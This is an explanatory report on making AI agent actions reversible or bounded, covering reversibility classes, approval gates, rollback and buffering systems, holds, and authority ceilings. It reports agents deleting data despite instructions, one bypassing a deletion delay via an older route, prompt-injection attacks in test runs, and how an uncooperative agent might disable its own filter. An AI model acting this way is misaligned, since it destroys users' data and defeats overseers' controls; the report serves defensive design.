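Waghmare and Sufi propose a more detailed set of labels, called Reversibility Classes, which they published in November 2026. They sort calls by what it would take to recover from them:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act freely | Listing a folder |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
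| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leaves an acceptable result | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Booking a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Changing who has access to a system |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Never act without explicit authorisation | Sending salaries to a client |

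R1 requires three conditions for full restoration: a complete record, the power to restore it without help, and no exposure to outsiders. A call is assigned the highest class of any of its effects. Its class can also depend on its details, since one tool can have both a harmless preview mode and a permanent delete mode.

A company may lower the class of an action if it documents a reason, such as a saved copy, but a deliberate disclosure to outsiders always stays in R4. Incidental notices are an exception, so if moving a file also notifies other people, the class depends only on whether someone can move the file back. This keeps routine work out of R4, but the notice itself can also reveal information.

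An unknown tool is rated R4 unless it carries labels from a trusted server. With trusted labels, read-only tools are rated R0 and tools that reach outside systems are rated R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones are rated R3 and the rest R1. No combination of MCP labels produces R2, because the standard has no way to express compensation. The cautious default is sensible, but a company that connects many unlabelled tools would still receive a prompt for nearly every call.

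### Whether the labels are right

With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers, putting 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half were R4. The 21% is a share of tools and is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, which is a share of calls, because an agent may read a hundred files for every message it sends.

For 481 tools, the researchers could compare their own class with the one the server's labels implied. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. A gate that required approval for tools classed R2 or higher would have treated 61 of them differently depending on which classification it used. Under the servers' labels, 20 tools that the researchers thought needed approval would have run without it, including 14 they classed as irreversible. Another 41 would have triggered prompts that the researchers considered unnecessary.

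Their own classes are also open to dispute. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, rated 148 and agreed with the draft class for 75. Of the ratings that differed, 67 were more cautious than the draft and six were less cautious. Disagreement was greatest over R1, where a mistake would let an agent change something without asking. Sufi reviewed all 31 tools that the draft classed as restorable, kept one in that class and rated five as irreversible.

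This can't be treated as a measured error rate, because Sufi, one of the paper's authors, approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them, and the sample included every tool from the two smallest classes, which were harder to judge. But if a co-author and an AI assistant can't reproduce the project's own labels, a company's staff may not sort tools consistently either. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see a change and who could reverse it, which often depends on the company rather than the tool.

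Whether a draft can be recovered after closing a browser tab can depend on the browser and the text editor. The researchers typed a draft into a simple text box, closed the tab and reopened it. The draft came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. With a richer text editor, it was lost in all three. Zhai and colleagues propose a *reversibility ratio* for each task, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the task's tools and is known before the work begins. The browser test suggests that a list of tools isn't enough to determine in advance whether an action can be undone.

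### How many prompts the classes save

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether their classes would put prompts in better places. They worked out where a gate would have paused the agent in 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, on simulated office, banking, travel and customer service tasks. An attacker had planted instructions in 949 of the runs and succeeded in 47. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47.

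The gate asked for approval before any call rated R2 or higher. It also tracked the session, and once an agent had read data, it rated any call that could send data out as R4 unless the call went to an approved address.

| When the gate asks | Attack actions caught, of 29 | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| For high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| For anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
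| By reversibility class, with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The gate based on reversibility caught all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the much simpler rule of asking for approval before every change. Both asked about 1.6 times per harmless run. All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a way for data to leave, since a web request can carry information out. Without that assumption, the gate caught no more attack actions than the simpler rule and asked four fewer times in 1,209 runs.

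Harmless runs averaged about seven tool calls, so the gate stopped roughly 22% of calls, far more than Anthropic's 0.8%. Part of the gap arises because customer service agents spend much of their time changing bookings and orders. The gate also stopped actions that someone could compensate for, which Anthropic's figure may not count as irreversible. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt. Saving copies of private files would have let some edits count as R1, but it would have removed only one prompt from the harmless runs.

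The test provides little evidence about overreach or mistaken targets, because attackers caused all of its harmful actions. No one answered the prompts either, so "caught" means only that the gate would have sent the action to a reviewer, who might have approved it.

### When undoing destroys someone else's work

Letting an agent make restorable changes freely assumes that reversing them does no harm. In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's edit change a file, sometimes followed by a colleague's edit, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change:

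| Method | No later edit | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved copy | Restores the file | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Put it back only if the file hasn't changed since | Restores the file | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge the versions | Restores the file | Removes only the agent's edit | Leaves the file alone |

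Each result held for all four tested versions of the file. The saved copy always restored the original text, so a test that checked only for that text would have passed every time.

The loss can be even harder to notice in a database. In SQLite, a common database program, the agent created a table and a colleague later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its state before the table was created, but also destroyed the colleague's row. A safer procedure checked for later additions and, finding the row, left the table in place.

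When a colleague had saved a newer change after the agent's, Git's usual command for undoing the latest saved change removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk. After an unfinished merge, the same command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. The researchers concluded that their R1 label for the Git operation needs a condition attached.

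These were small tests on invented files, with one edit at a time. They show that recovery can fail in these ways, but not how often it does. They also show that an R1 label can become wrong over time. An agent's edit may be safely restorable at noon but not an hour later, once somebody has built on it. The gate's decision can't take those later changes into account because it is made before the call.

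The suggested policy for R1 is to act and then notify, which gives people a chance to object before others build on the change. When Zhao and colleagues made the action in their experiment reversible, agents that had held back became more willing to act. But agents seem poor at notifying. Of the 12 older models that acted despite a count of two matching records, 11 told the user about the other record in at most half of those runs. Having the software send the notice would be more reliable, although the notice could include only what the agent did, not what it had been unsure about.

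### Possible recovery and guaranteed recovery

An action can also be reversible only if the recovery goes well. Planning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how to choose sequences of actions, distinguishes *weak reversibility*, where some way back exists from every outcome, from *strong reversibility*, where a recovery plan guarantees the return whatever happens. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add a price to each:

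weak cost = the cheapest way back from the worst outcome

strong cost = the most the recovery plan could end up costing, whatever happens

They then call an action *k-bounded* if the relevant cost is no more than a budget k.

Their example is a shopping agent that searches for an item, adds it to a cart and places an order. Every step costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart may fail because the item has just sold out. The agent can remove the item if the step succeeds, or search again for a product to consider if it fails. Either action returns the agent to where it started at a cost of 1, so adding to the cart is strongly reversible within a budget of 1.

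Placing an order is harder to undo. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel it, search again and put the item back in the cart, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the agent has to return it first, which brings the total, and therefore the weak cost, to 12. But the last step can fail if the item sells out again, and the agent then has to search and try once more. If the item eventually becomes available, the agent will get back to a full cart, but it may need any number of attempts, so the strong cost has no upper limit.

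Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could act alone when the strong cost is acceptably low and ask a person otherwise. This rule is better than checking whether an undo command exists, because it accounts for recoveries that fail. The company must also decide how much recovery it is willing to pay for.

Applying the rule requires a complete model of what each action can do. The researchers had such models for 1,871 actions in standard planning problems:

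| Result with every step costing 1 | Actions |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed recovery at a limited cost | 383 |
| Guaranteed recovery, but with no cost limit found | 506 |
| Possible recovery, with no guarantee found | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Undecided | 813 |

Their method searched only for a restricted kind of recovery, so some actions for which it found no guarantee or cost limit may have one. It left 43% of actions undecided even in small artificial worlds with known rules, and a company's file server has no such set of rules. The model also has to include everything that matters. In the shopping example, returning the parcel restores the earlier state only because the model leaves out the seller, who may have turned away another buyer. Trofimov and Novikov give a similar case, in which a supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it, and the withdrawal doesn't undo what the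 supplier did.

### Whether selective checks prevent losses

A system that refused every action without a known undo would not need a reviewer. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a gate in *POLAR*. An expert lists in advance which actions reverse or compensate for others, and the gate blocks any change for which it can't put together a good enough recovery plan. They tested it with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service.

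The gate improved task scores in 8 of 18 combinations of model and industry. Four of the six airline agents did better with it, but the model that performed best without the gate did worse with it in all three industries. In retail, the gate often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want. The scores don't measure harm, so they can't show how many bad actions the gate prevented. In the airline test, a version that blocked nearly every change improved one weak agent's score about as much as the full version did, so the benefit may have come largely from making a poor agent do less.

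Part of the case for asking a person instead comes from a simulation. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) modelled runs of 20 actions and chose a check for each action based on how likely it was to be wrong, how much harm it could do and whether it could be undone. Without checks, 32.8% of runs included a seriously harmful mistake. Checking only the most uncertain actions lowered that to 14.8%. With the same amount of computation, CASEL lowered it to 7.0% and sent 8.7% of actions to a person. Without the part that matches checks to reversibility, the share of runs with a seriously harmful mistake rose to 15.5%.

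That comparison depends heavily on how good the checks are. The simulation assumes that human approval removes 96% of errors and that an automated check removes 58%. Removing the reversibility part left only the automated check, so the harmful share would have risen even if the labels' only benefit was access to the stronger human check. Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, far below the 96% assumed for human approval.

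Selective checking can save a lot of work when an agent mostly reads or edits privately. That saving disappears if the labels are so cautious that every change goes to a person, as nearly happened in the replay. Careless labels save more work but let permanent actions through unchecked. A company can reduce this trade-off by labelling only the few tools it uses, based on its own backups and access rules, and leaving everything else in R4.

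Even with good labels, the reviewer must be careful, because a dangerous call is stopped only if it is labelled as dangerous and the reviewer then blocks it. The agent in the earlier calculations had a 63% chance of causing at least one irreversible loss over 10,000 calls. If the labels identify 90% of its dangerous calls and a reviewer stops half of those, the chance falls only to about 42%. Perfect labels with the same reviewer would lower it to 39%, while the original labels with a reviewer who stops 90% of the labelled dangerous calls would lower it to 17%.

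## Can actions be made reversible, or held back until a mistake shows?

A reviewer's mistake matters less if somebody can still repair the damage. Companies can change the systems their agents work in so that fewer actions are final. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser test, a text box that saved a copy after every change restored the whole draft in all three browsers, including Safari, which had lost an unsaved draft.

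*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal to build agents around reversible actions. It used "post-facto" validation, in which the agent acts, the user checks the result, and the system undoes it if necessary. This was an alternative to checking actions beforehand, as people can often judge a result more easily than a proposed command. Because some effects can't be undone, the design also limited how much damage an action could do.

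Rollback is still rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found any form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had ways to undo effects on the outside world, such as a payment.

### Saving a copy first

The simplest technique is to save the current state before each destructive action. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system with a component, Chronicle, that does this. Before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, or changes a setting, Chronicle copies the file's contents and properties and records which action prompted the copy. The user can restore the earlier version with a command. The agent runs as a separate process that can't alter the copies, so it couldn't cause a loss like the one at PocketOS, where the data and the backup were destroyed together.

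The main drawback is the storage the copies need. By default, Chronicle keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days. An agent that made 200 destructive changes a day would reach that limit halfway through the first day, so a mistake made in the morning might be impossible to undo by the evening.

A snapshot also has to include the right files. Fokou acknowledges that the system's safety checks inspect the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. Chronicle presumably has the same problem, because it can't copy the files a script is about to delete without first identifying them.

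OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), logs a file's earlier contents whenever it changes the file with its own tools. That log misses changes made in other ways, so OpenDev also takes a Git snapshot at every step that modifies files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Git doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive.

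Fokou claims that with Chronicle, "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible", but did not test whether Chronicle could restore anything. The evaluation measured false alarms, speed, and how many of 280 simulated attacks Chronicle blocked (98.9%). Chronicle can't recall an email or reverse a call to another company's service, and Fokou recommends human approval for those actions.

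In a small simulation, Waghmare and Sufi looked at 59 recorded calls in which an agent added text to a file. Only 15 met their conditions for relying on a private saved copy. All 15 files could be restored exactly, but restoring a saved copy can also erase later work, so this method is most useful when somebody notices the mistake quickly.

### Keeping changes apart until someone accepts them

With a buffer, nothing has to be restored, because the agent's changes don't reach the real files until somebody commits them. Zhong and colleagues built such a file system, YoloFS, after studying 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Where the outcome was clear, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to report disasters than small mistakes, so these shares probably overstate how bad a typical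 mistake is.

YoloFS works in three steps:

1. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS makes the change to a separate copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only hides it. The agent sees its own changes, while the originals stay as they were.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
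3. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own work.

Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten cases and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight cases. In the remaining three, it saw the changes and accepted them. One installation script overwrote the project's settings, and Claude Code judged the new contents "safe and expected".

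The originals survived in those three cases too, but only until a user committed the changes. The researchers did not test whether users would notice. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. In a separate speed test on a large project, the final commit included more than 100,000 files, a list too long for anyone to read.

YoloFS slowed file reads and writes by at most 2%, and committing 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it and needed the user's attention less than half as often.

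*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) applies buffering to an agent's calls more generally. The software that runs the agent counts a call as reversible only if it can hold the change in a *transaction buffer* and then commit it or roll it back. Any call it can't hold, such as sending an email or deleting a file on somebody else's server, goes to an approval gate. This is a sensible way to sort calls because it depends on what the software can undo, whereas a tool's name or label may be misleading.

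However, Metere's buffer normally commits a change once the operation has succeeded and been logged. That protects against a deletion that fails halfway, but not against a successful deletion of the wrong file. The buffer would help with that mistake only if the commit waited for somebody's confirmation, an option Metere mentions. Recovery from the buffer is also untested. In 27,000 simulated runs, Metere checked whether the log matched what had happened to the files, but the agents only read files or made irreversible changes, so they never used the buffer.

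### Deletion that stays recoverable

A recycle bin lets the agent's work go ahead immediately and delays only the permanent deletion of the data. Railway's 48-hour delay on deleting storage volumes works the same way. Nobody has to approve each deletion, and the company pays only for the extra storage.

The delay has to be longer than people take to notice the loss. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 83% of users whose reaction was known noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% remained unaware until somebody else found it. These figures leave out losses that nobody has discovered. A 48-hour delay would probably save a booking database, because customers would complain the next morning, but it probably wouldn't save old contracts that nobody opens until a court asks for them.

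The agent must also be unable to empty the recycle bin, and the bin must cover the operation that does the damage. Deletions made up 39% of the harmful operations in the reports. Another 44% were writes, such as replacing a file's contents, and an ordinary recycle bin doesn't keep the earlier version of an overwritten file. The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets, which a bin can't undo.

Sometimes the company wants a deletion to be final. If a customer asks it to erase their medical details and it keeps a recoverable copy for a month, someone could steal the copy in that time.

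### Making up for an action

When restoration is impossible, compensation is the next best option. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method, the *saga*, for handling long database tasks. Each step has a compensating step, and if the task fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. An agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

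Kang and colleagues describe two systems that use related ideas for agents. In SagaLLM, a language model works out the compensating steps when it plans the task. STRATUS, which repairs cloud systems, records the actions taken during a repair, and a separate agent undoes them if a measure of the problem's severity gets worse. SagaLLM's recovery is only as good as the compensating steps its model generated, and STRATUS can react only to harm that its measure detects.

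Zhai and colleagues give a more formal account that divides an agent's state into its context and the state of the world. The context is the instructions, results and conclusions the agent is working from, and the software can always roll it back by cutting off the later part. The agent can restore the state of the world only as far as its actions allow.

They apply this to users who change their minds partway through a task. Suppose an agent is arranging an indoor dinner and the user asks for an outdoor barbecue instead. The agent looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and can't simply be reversed, such as a message already sent. It returns its context to the point just before that action, compensates for what it did from that point on, and plans again. In one test run of this example, the agent kept eight earlier steps and compensated for one.

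Across 144 runs for each method, the selective method's results averaged 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 when the agent undid everything it could and started again. The difference was too small to be meaningful, but starting again discarded 11.4 completed steps per run, compared with 0.8 for the selective method. The tools were simulated, and the user always pointed out the problem. The test therefore shows how an agent can recover without losing much work once someone reports a mistake, but it did not measure how often anyone would report one.

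Zhai and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation once a conflicting action has happened. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it matters in practice because a better model can't lower the cancellation fee on a ticket it has already bought. A company can avoid the fee by choosing a supplier that offers free cancellation.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state without undoing its actions can cause new harm. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. If the software restores the agent from a copy saved before the transfer, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. The second request carries a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks in that study guaranteed that a call would take effect exactly once. Wang and colleagues describe a safer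 procedure, in which the agent checks with the service whether the original request went through before retrying.

### Holding messages and payments

Restoring files can't take back a message that somebody has read, but an agent system can delay sending it. While an agent works, *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds external actions, such as messages, in an *outbox*. At the end of the task, Cordon checks everything together, then either commits the files and sends the messages or discards both.

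Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single call shows. In the researchers' example, an agent investigating a system failure reads a log that contains a secret key, writes a summary and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine. But Cordon records that the summary came from the log and the message from the summary, so it can stop the message before the key gets out.

The researchers built 45 tasks that each led to a forbidden effect. An unprotected agent caused the effect in all 45, imitations of existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The same team designed the tasks and the rules, so the perfect score shows that the method can work but doesn't measure how often it would catch a mistake that no rule covers.

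They also measured how well Cordon could undo local changes, using five scripted failures with three trials each:

| Method | Median time to roll back | Leftover differences in files (median) | Trials in which work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

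Restoring files with Git left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Deleting those too solved most of the problem, but Git still didn't restore some file permissions. This is one of the few direct measurements of recovery, although 15 trials of known failures are weak evidence of how Cordon would handle an unexpected one.

When Cordon paused for approval and the user approved everything, the average task took 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 without Cordon. A reviewer who is asleep or in a meeting would add a much longer delay. Holding messages also prevents the agent from doing work that depends on the replies, such as placing an order when it must first ask the supplier for a price.

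Holding an action back also lengthens the time between checking it and carrying it out. Chen and colleagues' rules therefore require the final check to use the user's current instructions and permissions, not those from when the task began. Once Cordon has released a message, it can only record what it sent and help with compensation.

### What a delay is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why waiting can be valuable when a decision is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher considered a piece of wild land that somebody could develop now or leave alone for now. Development rules out preservation, but waiting keeps both choices open. If people expect to learn more about what each choice is worth, keeping both open has a value of its own, which economists call *option value*. It exists even for someone who cares only about the average result. Henry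 showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages, and ignore what they might learn later, will choose the irreversible option too often.

Suppose an agent is about to place an order that nobody can cancel. The order has a 0.9 probability of being right, which would gain the company 10, and a 0.1 probability of being wrong, which would lose it 60. A one-day hold costs 1 and reveals whether the order is right.

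order now = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

hold for a day = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8

Ordering immediately gains 3 on average, but waiting gains 5 more, because the hold avoids an expected loss of 6 and reduces the gain by only 1.

This calculation assumes that the truth always comes out during the hold. If somebody catches only a share q of the wrong orders, and never cancels a right one, the expected value is 2 + 6q:

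| What happens during the hold | Wrong orders caught | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No hold | – | 3 |
| Nobody looks | 0% | 2 |
| A reviewer does as well as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 2.8 |
| A monitor does as well as auto mode in the same test | 89% | 7.3 |
| The truth always comes out | 100% | 8 |

The hold benefits the company only if it catches more than one wrong order in six. If a reviewer caught as small a share as Anthropic's testers did, the company would be slightly worse off than with no hold. But those testers saw only the command, and a day's delay could produce better evidence, such as a colleague asking why the order is so large. Gmail can hold an outgoing email for up to 30 seconds, which gives the sender time to notice a wrong address but is rarely long enough for anyone else to notice a mistake.

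More generally, a hold pays off when:

chance of catching the mistake × chance of a mistake × size of the loss > cost of the hold

If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, a hold that costs $1 is worthwhile only when the harmful action would cost more than $10,000, even if the reviewer catches every harmful action. Holding every action for a day would therefore waste a lot of money. Saved copies and recoverable deletion make more sense for routine work because they cost almost nothing per action. Longer holds are better for the few actions where a mistake is fairly likely or would be very expensive.

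### What nobody can take back, and what cannot wait

None of these recovery techniques can reverse a disclosure or an injury. If an agent directs a warehouse robot into a worker, the company can pay for treatment and lost wages, but that does not undo the injury. Both kinds of harm have to be prevented before the action takes effect.

Effects on other people can also make it wrong to restore the earlier state. Suppose a letting agency's AI agent wrongly rejects an application for a flat, and the agency signs a lease with somebody else. Correcting the record would not get the first applicant the flat, and giving it to them now would harm the new tenant. A short hold before the rejection went out could have prevented this, but only if someone had rechecked the application during the hold.

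Waiting can also do permanent harm. The case for delay assumes that the company can still act afterwards, but an offer may expire or a fault may get worse. In the example of the order, waiting is better than ordering immediately only if the chance of the offer disappearing during the one-day hold is below about 56%. If the delay also caused damage worth more than 5, waiting would be the wrong choice even if the offer were certain to remain open.

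Designers therefore have to decide what happens if nobody responds before a hold ends. Fokou's system refuses an action that needs approval if nobody answers within 300 seconds, a limit the user can change. Refusal is a safe default for deleting a database, but a patient could die if the system blocks a hospital agent's message warning a doctor about a dangerous blood test result.

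## Can limits on authority set in advance replace watching?

Holds, saved copies and monitors help only if somebody or something recognises a mistake in time. A limit on what an agent can do does not depend on this. If a company gives its purchasing agent a prepaid card with €5,000 on it, bad orders on that card can cost the company at most €5,000 in total, whether or not anyone reads the agent's log. As the accumulation formula shows, a bad order is still almost certain over enough purchases, but the card limits the loss.

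### What a limit can cover

| Limit on | Example | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The agent may move files but not delete them | It moves the salary list to a folder that clients can open |
| Target | It may change only the marketing folder | It deletes the only copy of a contract kept there |
| Amount | It may spend €5,000 in total | It pays all €5,000 to a fraudster |
| Time | Its permission ends on Friday evening | It empties a folder on Thursday |
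| Place | It may work only in the test environment | It destroys test results that exist nowhere else |

A limit on amount has to cap the total as well as each order. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and name two main unsolved problems: limits on what permitted calls add up to, and enforcement while the agent runs. The cap also has to cover all agents together. A hundred branch offices with a €5,000 card each could lose €500,000, and agents running copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

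Expiry dates mainly protect against credentials that people have forgotten. If the token that Crane created for managing web domains had expired before the agent found it, the agent could not have used it to delete PocketOS's data. An expiry date gives much less protection during a task, because an agent can do all its damage in seconds.

### Earned authority under a fixed ceiling

People usually extend trust gradually. A company might let a new agent rename files in one folder, and after a month of good work let it reorganise the whole drive. In July 2026, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, worked out how to do this without letting an agent earn its way to unlimited power. In their model, each grant fixes three things at the start:

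- the effect ceiling, which is the full set of effects the agent may ever cause under the grant;
- the starting authority, which is the part of that set the agent may use at first;
- the *transition envelope*, which lists the changes to the agent or its task that the grant can survive.

The software can reduce the agent's authority at any time. It can increase it only if the agent meets a stated standard of evidence, such as a record of passed tests. In either case, the software then applies the same rule:

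active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both". If the agent's record supports letting it delete files but the ceiling allows only moving them, the agent still can't delete anything. Only a new grant from the principal can raise the ceiling.

The transition envelope deals with agents that change after approval. A company might authorise a coding agent to diagnose a failed test, and the agent might later acquire a tool that uses the network or hand part of the work to another agent. Sometimes only the task changes, as when an agent finishes testing a program and starts releasing it to customers. If a change falls outside the envelope, the software suspends the grant before the next consequential action, even if that action is under the ceiling.

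Zhang and Zhang prove that no action can exceed the ceiling as long as each part of this chain holds:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The software can check the second and third links. The first is harder to check, because the description of a call has to cover everything the call will do. In the July incident, a command for comparing two versions of a database wiped the live one. A gate that classed that command as a comparison would have let it through, and the proof would not have applied.

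The proof also assumes that every consequential action passes through the gate, that the agent can't alter the gate, and that any authority the agent hands to another agent stays under a ceiling too. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, so the proof is mainly useful as a list of what a company has to get right.

If an agent can produce the evidence for its own promotion, for example by running the tests itself, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to raise its authority to the ceiling. The company should therefore plan for an attack as if the agent already had all the authority the ceiling allows, even if it uses little today. Starting the agent with little authority still reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes. To guarantee that an attacker can't reach the ceiling, the company needs evidence that the agent can't manufacture, such as an outside audit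 or a manager's signature.

Zhang and Zhang use this result to criticise schemes in which good performance eventually removes the last limit. They also warn that authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there unless unused permissions lapse.

No experiment has tested the envelope, so nobody knows how often it would suspend an agent for a harmless change. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether an action is what the principal wanted. If the ceiling allows an agent to delete files in "2019 old", the agent can delete the contracts in that folder even if the principal wanted to keep them.

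### Authority that shrinks when the evidence stops applying

An agent's good record can stop being relevant when conditions change, even if it is still accurate. For example, a record of trading well in calm markets is a poor guide to what an agent will do when prices crash. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a scheme that ties an agent's authority to whether the evidence supporting it still fits current conditions.

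Shajari tested preset limits on an agent's authority in a simulated trading system. The principal had set a ceiling of $30,000 per order, and the policy in force let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the test switched the market from normal to unfamiliar conditions, the software cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading. The agent could then only propose simulated orders, which a person had to approve. It regained its earlier authority when normal conditions returned.

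Another test covered outdated approvals. The software approved an order, the agent's authority shrank, and the agent then tried to use the old approval. The gateway rejected the order before it reached the simulated broker. This addresses the case of the employee who approves deleting a folder on Monday, before a colleague moves the contracts into it, provided the system detects the move and treats it as relevant.

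The scheme doesn't determine how cautious to be, so somebody still has to choose a policy. Given the same evidence about the unfamiliar market, one policy cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

These were all scripted software tests, which show that the program followed its rules, but not that an agent under those rules would lose less money. Shajari did not test the parts of the design that shrink an agent's authority after it behaves badly or expand it step by step from a low start. The tests also didn't include a real broker, which might carry out an order just after the agent's authority changed.

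The scheme reacts only to changes that somebody has listed and that the system can detect. If an unlisted condition arises, the agent keeps its full authority. Bad behaviour is also a late signal when the harm is permanent, because the loss itself may be the evidence that an agent has become unreliable.

### Why the limit has to sit outside the agent

Instructions are the easiest limit to write, but also the easiest for an agent to break. Crane says PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an AI safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox anyway.

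A filter built into the agent's own program is stronger than an instruction, but an agent that can run code there may be able to replace the filter or simply not call it. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, set out what a control needs if it is to hold against an uncooperative agent:

- It runs as a separate process that the agent can't modify.
- It sits on the only path from the agent to the effect, so the agent can't choose whether to consult it.
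- It denies the action if it is unreachable, returns an error or gives an answer nobody can read.

They also ask for a signed log that outsiders can verify, which could reveal a control that has begun approving everything. Dobrin and Chmiel developed a product based on this design, but the requirements come from long-established security practice. When a control denies by default, a fault in it stops the agent's work. Allowing by default is worse for irreversible actions, because the agent could do anything whenever its control crashed.

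The single-path requirement is the hardest to meet. PocketOS's agent, for example, avoided Railway's deletion delay by using an older route. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) propose a method for finding such routes. For each dangerous action, an analyst lists every combination of parties that could cause it, including through software updates, account recovery and maintenance tools. They applied the method to a protocol from their own security company and found that the normal route required five separately controlled parts of the system to cooperate, but replacing a certificate opened a route that required only three.

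Similarly, a company may deny its agent permission to delete files but let it read the administrator's email. If the file server emails password-reset links, the agent can use one to get into the administrator's account, which has permission to delete everything. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst using their method may not find every such route.

### Limits written by ordinary users

Even a well-enforced limit protects only against what its author thought to exclude. The study of user-written policies tested how well people without software backgrounds set such limits. One group set their rules before the simulated day of email, travel and shopping described earlier. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

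The researcher, Ting Yan, preregistered the study, recording the planned analysis before collecting the data. In the first sample of 94 people, who were randomly assigned to groups, those with policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2). Only 16 people were in the policy group, so Yan recruited more for that group alone. In the full sample of 113, the gap was 20.1 points. The later recruits weren't randomly assigned, but the similar gap in the first sample suggests that they didn't create the difference. The policy group also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with an automated monitor, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

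The policies did badly mainly because they seldom decided anything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules:

| Rule covering the overreach | Attempts | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 66 (33%) |
| Never | 31 | 31 |
| Allow | 15 | 0 |

The rules that did settle the matter in advance blocked 31 of 46 attempts (67%). This isn't a fair test of firm rules, because people who choose "never" may be more cautious in general, but it does show that most of the failures happened when participants were prompted for approval. Participants with policies approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything by hand. The study can't explain why, but having written rules may have made people feel safer, or the more cautious people may have avoided some prompts by choosing "never".

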